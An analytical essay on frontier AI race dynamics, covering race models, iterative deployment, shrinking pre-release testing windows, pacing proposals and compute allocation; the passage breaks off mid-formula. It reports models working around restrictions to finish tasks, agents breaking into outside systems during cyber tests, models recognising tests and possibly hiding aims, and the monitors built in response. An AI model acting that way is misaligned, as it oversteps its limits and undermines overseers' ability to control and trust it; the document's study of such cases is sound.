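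Leading AI laboratories are usually only months ahead of their rivals. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei put the usual gap between US frontier laboratories at no more than a few months, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese, so the second figure is also a rough measure of the gap between closed and open models. Earlier estimates from Epoch AI are similar or shorter. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These comparisons use released models, so they exclude any lead a company has in models it hasn't released.

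Suppose the imagined laboratory starts four months ahead of its closest rival, and every monthly update is a month of progress. If it begins its three-year programme at full size, each update takes two months, and it falls back half a month against the rival every month. The rival draws level after eight months and is 14 months ahead when the programme ends. The new training method would have to be worth 14 months of ordinary progress for the laboratory to catch up. If the laboratory instead gives the programme only five units of compute a month in the first year, it can keep releasing monthly and keep its full lead that year.

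Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models competition from a rival as a 12-month limit on how late any new capability may arrive. By Amodei's figures, a 12-month delay is at the upper end of what an American company could allow itself when competing with Chinese developers, and much too long when competing with another American company.

### A race in which caution costs speed

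*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models how far such pressure might push teams to cut corners on safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

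A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" e measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

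s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

With two teams and both µ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither team gains from this risk, because each wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe.

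The risk is higher when teams know their capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk rises to 67 per cent. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team can set its safety level equal to its lead without falling behind. The average lead is one-third, so the risk is again 67 per cent. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for some other cases.

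| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More rivals and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. The danger falls as µ rises, because skill then matters more relative to corner-cutting. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

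The last column is the most relevant to foundational capability research. If such research gives a careful laboratory a large lead, the laboratory can use that lead to improve safety. The model assumes that a team takes as much care as its lead allows, but a real laboratory might not.

The model also has only one winner and assumes that safety work always slows a team down. With only one round, teams can't see a rival slow down and then respond, so learning about a close rival gives them a reason to hurry but no chance to reach an understanding. The assumption about speed fails for some safety work, such as training on human preferences, which made language models easier to sell.

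### Why companies might race at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching AGI exceeds the expected benefit.

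In a hypothetical race between three companies, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each of them, including any that stayed out. If one company stays out, the other two cause a catastrophe with a probability of 30 per cent, so its expected result is −30. If it joins, the probability rises to 33 per cent, but it gets a one-in-three chance at a prize worth 60 if there is no catastrophe, so its expected result is about −20. Joining is therefore better than staying out, although all three would prefer that nobody raced. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes a similar trap for states that deploy AI early despite expecting to lose by it.

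In this model, giving each company more money or compute always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can make the race safer if there are few companies, because each has a prize worth protecting, but they make it more dangerous if there are many. A limit on compute could therefore help or harm safety, depending on the number of companies.

If one company can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, according to the economic model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This is the model's most useful result for a single laboratory, but the commitment has to be believable, and a press release probably isn't enough. The companies in the model also choose only once, so nobody can find out later that a promise was empty.

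*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can observe each other and change course. At every moment, each chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race), while safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading company's capability is above the safety level, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

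The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how risky it is to race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. Both earn more by racing than they would by staying at the safety level together.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves. Both companies would prefer restraint, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and an unconditional race can't, because even a company whose rival never slows down gains by holding back for a while.

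When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ at 0.9, where both companies would be better off if both held back. But if the leader holds back until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows down, the leader earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing.

Hassabis called the race a prisoners' dilemma at Stanford, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes that description, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that it fits only some races. When racing carries a moderate risk for the companies, a company that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to defect. The problem is that it can't be sure its rival will hold back, and inspections might provide that assurance. When the risk to the companies is low, they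 don't want restraint, and only a government that cares about everyone else's losses has a reason to impose it.

Faster safety progress (a higher g) also makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is above the safety level. When g is 0.5, the companies race. If g rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and restraint can last. This is a strong argument for foundational safety research, which could change what rivals find profitable as well as make one company's models safer. But the model takes g as given, so it can't show which company would fund the research.

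Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models from their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A company that breaks the understanding then builds up a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In most of the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds to the danger because their teams could only use it to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to check on each other, which seems closer to the situation of laboratories that release a model every few weeks.

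### "If we wait, someone worse wins"

People at frontier laboratories often defend their speed by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise develop transformative AI first. Even if this is true, it may be a poor reason to hurry.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of building transformative AI before its only rival. Its AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the laboratory hurries, and a 5 per cent chance if it takes time for safety research. The rival's AI has a 15 per cent chance. If the laboratory hurries, the total risk of disaster is 12 per cent. If waiting reduces its chance of winning to 50 per cent, the total risk falls to 10 per cent, even though the riskier rival wins more often. Waiting raises the total risk only if the laboratory's chance of winning drops below 30 per cent.

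The laboratory has more reason to hurry if its rival is much less careful. If the rival's AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the laboratory should wait only if it would still have at least a 48 per cent chance of winning. The argument for speed is strongest when the rival is close behind and far more reckless, and when the winner keeps its lead. It is much weaker for two American companies with similar safeguards.

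The example also assumes that the rival does not react to the laboratory's choice. If the laboratory's patience leads a rival with a 15 per cent risk to take more care and cut it to 10 per cent, waiting is better even if the laboratory is certain to lose. Speeding up can have the opposite effect, because a company that does so to stay ahead of a reckless rival looks reckless to other companies, which can lead them to speed up too.

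The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic may have been right about their predecessors, but each new company added a competitor. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and they helped found OpenAI that year. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about how to develop AI safely. In the first version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ and e at 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's example leads other companies to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence.

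A laboratory may not need to lead if following is cheap. The leader pays for failed experiments, and everyone else learns which approach worked. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one about four months later. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A laboratory that deliberately stayed a few months behind could spend the savings on foundational research.

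This strategy would stop working if leaders kept their best models to themselves, since followers would have nothing to copy. It would also become riskier if AI sped up research so much that a short lag mattered as much as Ruthenis feared. Amodei wants the government to crack down on distillation, which would make following more expensive for Chinese laboratories and perhaps for cautious ones.

### The proposals to slow down together

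If no company can wait for long alone, several could wait together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. By late September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatories.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for safety, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and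 limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Some coordination between competitors would need government support, because the law may not allow it otherwise.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed him, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported, but they didn't all mean the same thing. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk doubted that research would slow down but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Withholding alone could make matters worse, on Fudenberg and Koh's account, because rivals would know less about what each company had built.

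Governments were less receptive. President Trump dismissed the calls two days later and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said the proposal was an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a joint commitment at the White House, but it was voluntary and non-binding, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

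Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what Congress might require. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally using advanced models, host outside evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. A government body could block unsafe models. A new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build a more powerful successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that he still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He would restrain China with tighter controls on chips and better protection of American models.

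The waiting period would delay every generation of self-improving AI. The delays would add up to an extra year after four to six generations, assuming that companies couldn't use the wait to prepare the next step. That year would be valuable for safety research with many steps that must be done in order, but it is much less than the decade Hassabis had in mind.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it would use up half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although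 Hassabis had endorsed the September call.

Anthropic's shares were trading 8 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay, at about $99, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). They rose further that week. A few days of trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, and the delay was only six weeks. Still, the rise suggests that a listed company can announce a short delay without an immediate crisis.

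### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about restraining the officials who could switch it off. Karpf (2026) had complained in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was proposing to set the speed of a race that his own company was winning.

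The charge is more convincing for some of the rules than for others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, unless the law exempts small companies. The waiting period would most affect the company with the strongest model and would hardly affect a start-up two years behind. However, it would also protect a leading company from a rival about to overtake it.

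Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a reason to support such rules besides public spirit or a wish to hurt start-ups. A company that wants to be more careful may want the law to bind its rivals, so that it can slow down without losing. But in their model, merging competitors can also reduce the danger, and a company hoping for a monopoly would ask for mergers too.

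## Do frequent releases make the transition safer?

All these proposals treat slowing down as the cautious choice. OpenAI has long argued that holding models back is also dangerous, and that iterative deployment in many small steps is safer. If OpenAI is right, a lab that spends five years on foundational capability research and then releases a far stronger model takes a greater risk than one that releases something every month.

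### The argument for small steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write rules, and mistakes do less harm while the systems are weak. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so the company trusted a quick cycle of release and correction more than abstract planning. It also wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get AGI right. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race.

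In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the assumptions behind its policy of frequent releases. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump. In that case, today's systems are mainly a chance to practise, and a developer should handle them with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI says that is why it first held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Three Observations*, also from 2025, Altman argued that launching early and often lets society and the technology adapt to each other.

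Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history, as Fortune (2025) reported. The history is at least debatable, since OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, which looks a lot like iterative deployment. His more important complaint was that the statement inclined the company to release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer that releases models to find their faults has to release them before it knows what the faults are, so it needs a rule for how much doubt to accept. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides part of such a rule. Under it, the company won't deploy a model whose capabilities reach the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development.

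OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the most detailed example of the policy at work. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for long periods and let some of its staff use it under monitoring. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, a behaviour that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time. Then it restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.

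This is decent evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, although it comes from OpenAI, whose policy it supports. But the users were OpenAI's own employees, so the company learned this without releasing anything to the public.

### What has to be true for it to work

Iterative deployment works only if faults show up in models too weak to do great damage, if developers can correct them before the next release, and if the lessons hold for stronger models.

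Wide use exposes rare faults that testing can miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while a million customer sessions will produce it about 100 times. But somebody still has to notice the faults, and some don't appear while a model is weak. Kokotajlo fears that a model might hide its aims, and such a model could behave well through a dozen releases.

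Feedback also takes time. If a fault takes 75 days to notice, explain and correct, a company that releases at Anthropic's average pace of one model every 25 days will launch three more models before the correction is ready. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the flattery was obvious, but subtler faults will take longer.

OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is useful but "not definitive" for later ones. For example, the company had designed its tests around models that worked for shorter periods than its long-running model.

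The benefit to institutions is the most doubtful part of the argument. Suppose models improve by 12 units a year, on an invented scale. With yearly releases, the public faces one jump of 12 units, and with monthly releases it faces twelve steps of one unit. But if monthly releases bring in enough revenue or competition to double the pace of improvement, a ministry that needs a year to change a rule has to catch up with 24 units instead of 12. Smaller steps make it easier to trace a fault to the change that caused it, but for schools, courts and regulators, how far AI moves in a year probably matters more than the size of each step.

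### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether the need to learn about a new technology is a reason to adopt it quickly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for gradual adoption. They model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the industries using it can't switch back.

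In their worked example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and each industry using the technology then has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming, and after 20 such years the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. The best plan is to let the least dangerous industries switch to the new technology first and the others follow, which takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, the switch should take almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves would switch too early, since they bear only part of the harm.

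Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that learning generally favours faster adoption. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman because he assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, so they learn nothing by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few of them use AI, so early use adds risk without providing any information.

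Gans' model has two periods. To take invented figures, suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, that there is a 30 per cent chance it also does damage of 35, and that later benefits count as much as early ones. A first period of full use then loses 0.5 on average, so nobody would adopt AI for that period alone. But full use always reveals any harm, and use by half the public reveals it half the time. The alternative is to wait one period, test the system in a laboratory, and release it fully if the tests find no harm.

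| Choice in the first period | Expected value if people can stop using AI | Expected value if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 6.5 | −1.0 |
| Release to half the public | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Wait, with tests that catch every harm | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Wait, with tests that catch half of harms | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Whether frequent releases make the transition safer depends on how good the tests are and whether a release can be reversed. On these figures, laboratory testing is better than a reversible release only if it catches more than 93 per cent of harms. If the release can't be reversed, waiting is better than a release of any size as long as the tests catch more than 22 per cent.

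A company that runs a model on its own computers can easily undo a release by switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 three days after launch. But it cannot recall a model once others have downloaded the weights, or withdraw the news that a new method works once rivals have heard it. Gans' argument is therefore strongest for ordinary faults in models that stay on their developer's computers, and does little to justify a release that sets off a race.

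Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn something from early use and suggest that a few industries could experiment. Gans accepts that laboratory tests may be the cheapest way to learn, but thinks they miss harms that arise only as people change their behaviour. For example, an AI tool might discourage students when schools first adopt it but help them once teachers have adjusted, and a laboratory test would detect neither effect.

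Gans also gives a reason to do foundational capability research. Discovering that a system is harmful is much more useful if there is a safer kind to switch to, but commercial pressure tends to concentrate work on a few designs. By the time the harm appears, the dominant design may be too far ahead to replace. He recommends funding basic research on the designs that companies neglect.

Neither assumption is true on its own, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology it can't scale back down. The company may gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. The policy with the best guaranteed result caps how much the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes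 in. A company with private reasons for worry can go slower than the cap, so the cap holds back only companies that want to go faster.

Such a cap would limit how much capability or use a company adds in a given time. It wouldn't limit the number of releases, so a company could release an update every week and stay within the cap. Amodei's proposed wait between generations is a simpler version of the same idea, but the length of a fixed wait doesn't depend on what people learn during it.

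### What deadlines do to testing

Frequent releases are less useful for learning if they leave no time to look for faults beforehand. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for its new model o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said that OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They also said it had used only older, weaker models for some of the specialised misuse tests it had promised. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless".

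OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster and that the unfinished versions it gave testers were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published records suggest that not every tester had only "days". OpenAI's safety report on o3 lists METR's evaluation as 15 days long, while METR puts it at three weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures and those in the table from companies' launch reports and METR's own. The figures cover only cases where somebody disclosed a length.

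| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

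For comparison, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Of the tests in the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close to that minimum.

Short testing periods have already limited outside evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix their own mistakes. But longer tests occupy the company's staff and may delay a release, so a company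 that launches a model every few weeks has a strong reason to keep them short.

In July 2026, some testers still got days instead of weeks for testing, and many had to share one connection with a usage limit, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed such problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

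More time would not make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes this even harder. By Gans' reasoning, weak tests are a reason to learn from use. But a company can't fairly make that argument if its tests are weak because it rushed them.

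OpenAI has since shown that it can delay a release. When it slowed work on Astra in August 2026, it also paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company made that decision because of a capability threshold it had set before it knew the launch date.

Some insiders still think the pressure is too great. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, including Astra's, resigned in October. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that fixing this will require changing their culture as well as their rules. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the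 company denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### The incidents of 2026 happened during testing

AI models can be dangerous during testing, although both sides of this debate assume that danger begins when the public gets a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over the next two months, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during similar tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

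Changing the pace of releases would not by itself have prevented these incidents, because none of them came through a public product. A laboratory that released nothing, as Ilya Sutskever planned for Safe Superintelligence before he reconsidered, would still have to train and test its models. Rushing may have contributed, since isolating a test properly takes engineers' time, but OpenAI didn't mention its release schedule as a cause in its August statement on the break-in.

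That statement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), shows that much of the remedy was internal to the company. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened their training environments. It put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs gave better evidence of how the model would behave. It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training and inference run in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If staff can't dismiss a serious alert as false within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the runs it covers.

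A defender of iterative deployment could reply that OpenAI learned from a failure before anything worse happened. But Hugging Face had not agreed to be involved, and such failures could do more harm with each new model, whether or not the developer sells it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. If so, evaluators would have to start work long before a launch. OpenAI moved towards this on 16 November, when it signed agreements for Apollo, METR and two other organisations to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, far longer than any test in the table. Their checks will include whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI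 would notice if models did so.

Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, including evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the plan but points out that it falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The plan may be more useful for foundational safety research than another product launch, because it lets outsiders study a model's aims as they form during training.

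### Releasing in stages

A company can give a model to a few users before releasing it to everyone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that the best regulation has a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a trial under controlled conditions. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. Taxing harm doesn't work as well, because developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

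Anthropic did something similar without a regulator in the nine weeks between Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Fable 5 (June 2026). In a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software, which gave defenders a head start over attackers. The safeguards on Fable 5 then passed some public requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

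The value of the head start is hard to judge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. If rivals needed the full seven months to catch up, Anthropic used less than a third of the time available. OpenAI expects such abilities to spread quickly beyond the few American laboratories that have them, so the time is limited in any case. Organisations outside the programme got no head start.

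Staged release doesn't require a company to release less often. Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 during the same nine weeks.

A developer can learn nearly as much about some faults from a small release as from a large one. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a company needs about 30,000 sessions, which 100 organisations could provide by running 300 each. After that, adding millions of users would mostly increase the damage the fault does. But a small release is only this informative if the early users resemble the later ones. Approved companies don't include criminals or teenagers who talk to a chatbot all night, so a developer can learn about those users only from a wider release or from people who imitate them well.

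Restricting a model can also exclude people who might find its faults. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, it left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI let the institute test Astra before launch. But later in September the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. This could leave British testers with even less time before a release.

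## How should a laboratory divide its computing power?

Longer tests, staged trials and long research programmes all use chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. Outsiders know roughly how a few laboratories divide their chips between customers and research, but they know much less about how much of that research is aimed beyond the next product.

### What the published figures show

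Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

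Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each run from the number of chips, how long they ran and their rental price. For GPT-4.5, the largest run of that period, it estimated 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $346 million. For most other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in the training run and divided it by the rate a chip achieves in practice, which is well below its theoretical maximum.

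Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also estimated the share for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 per cent.

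These figures don't measure foundational research. The other 77 to 90 per cent would include any years-long search for a new way to train models, but it also includes small trial runs for the next product, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company trained and never released. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

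If followers can skip experiments that a leader has already run, we would expect them to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't. Data from only three companies, with wide error margins, isn't enough to show whether the pattern holds generally.

The share of computing power that goes to customers rather than research has moved in opposite directions at the two largest independent laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. Tom's Hardware calculated the half-year figures for Anthropic from the company's filing.

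| Laboratory and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about a quarter | about three-quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 66% |

In the Anthropic rows, the remainder is free access to Claude, which could account for up to 7 per cent of compute in 2026. Research, defined broadly enough to include work on the next Claude, took a growing share of compute while Anthropic was releasing a model every few weeks, so frequent releases did not reduce that share.

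Anthropic also cannot easily say how much was long-term. Gan notes from the filing that the company plans its shared pool of chips "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure total effort. A team that studies a model's internal workings, for example, may need ten good researchers more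 than another 10,000 chips. Still, 6 per cent is small enough that doubling it would take little compute from the rest of the laboratory.

### Three uses for one stock of chips

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a laboratory should divide its compute during a dangerous "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed it lasts 18 months. A regulator sets the share of compute that goes to capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), and every chip has exactly one use:

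x + s + i = 1

The starting split is 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at a pace of

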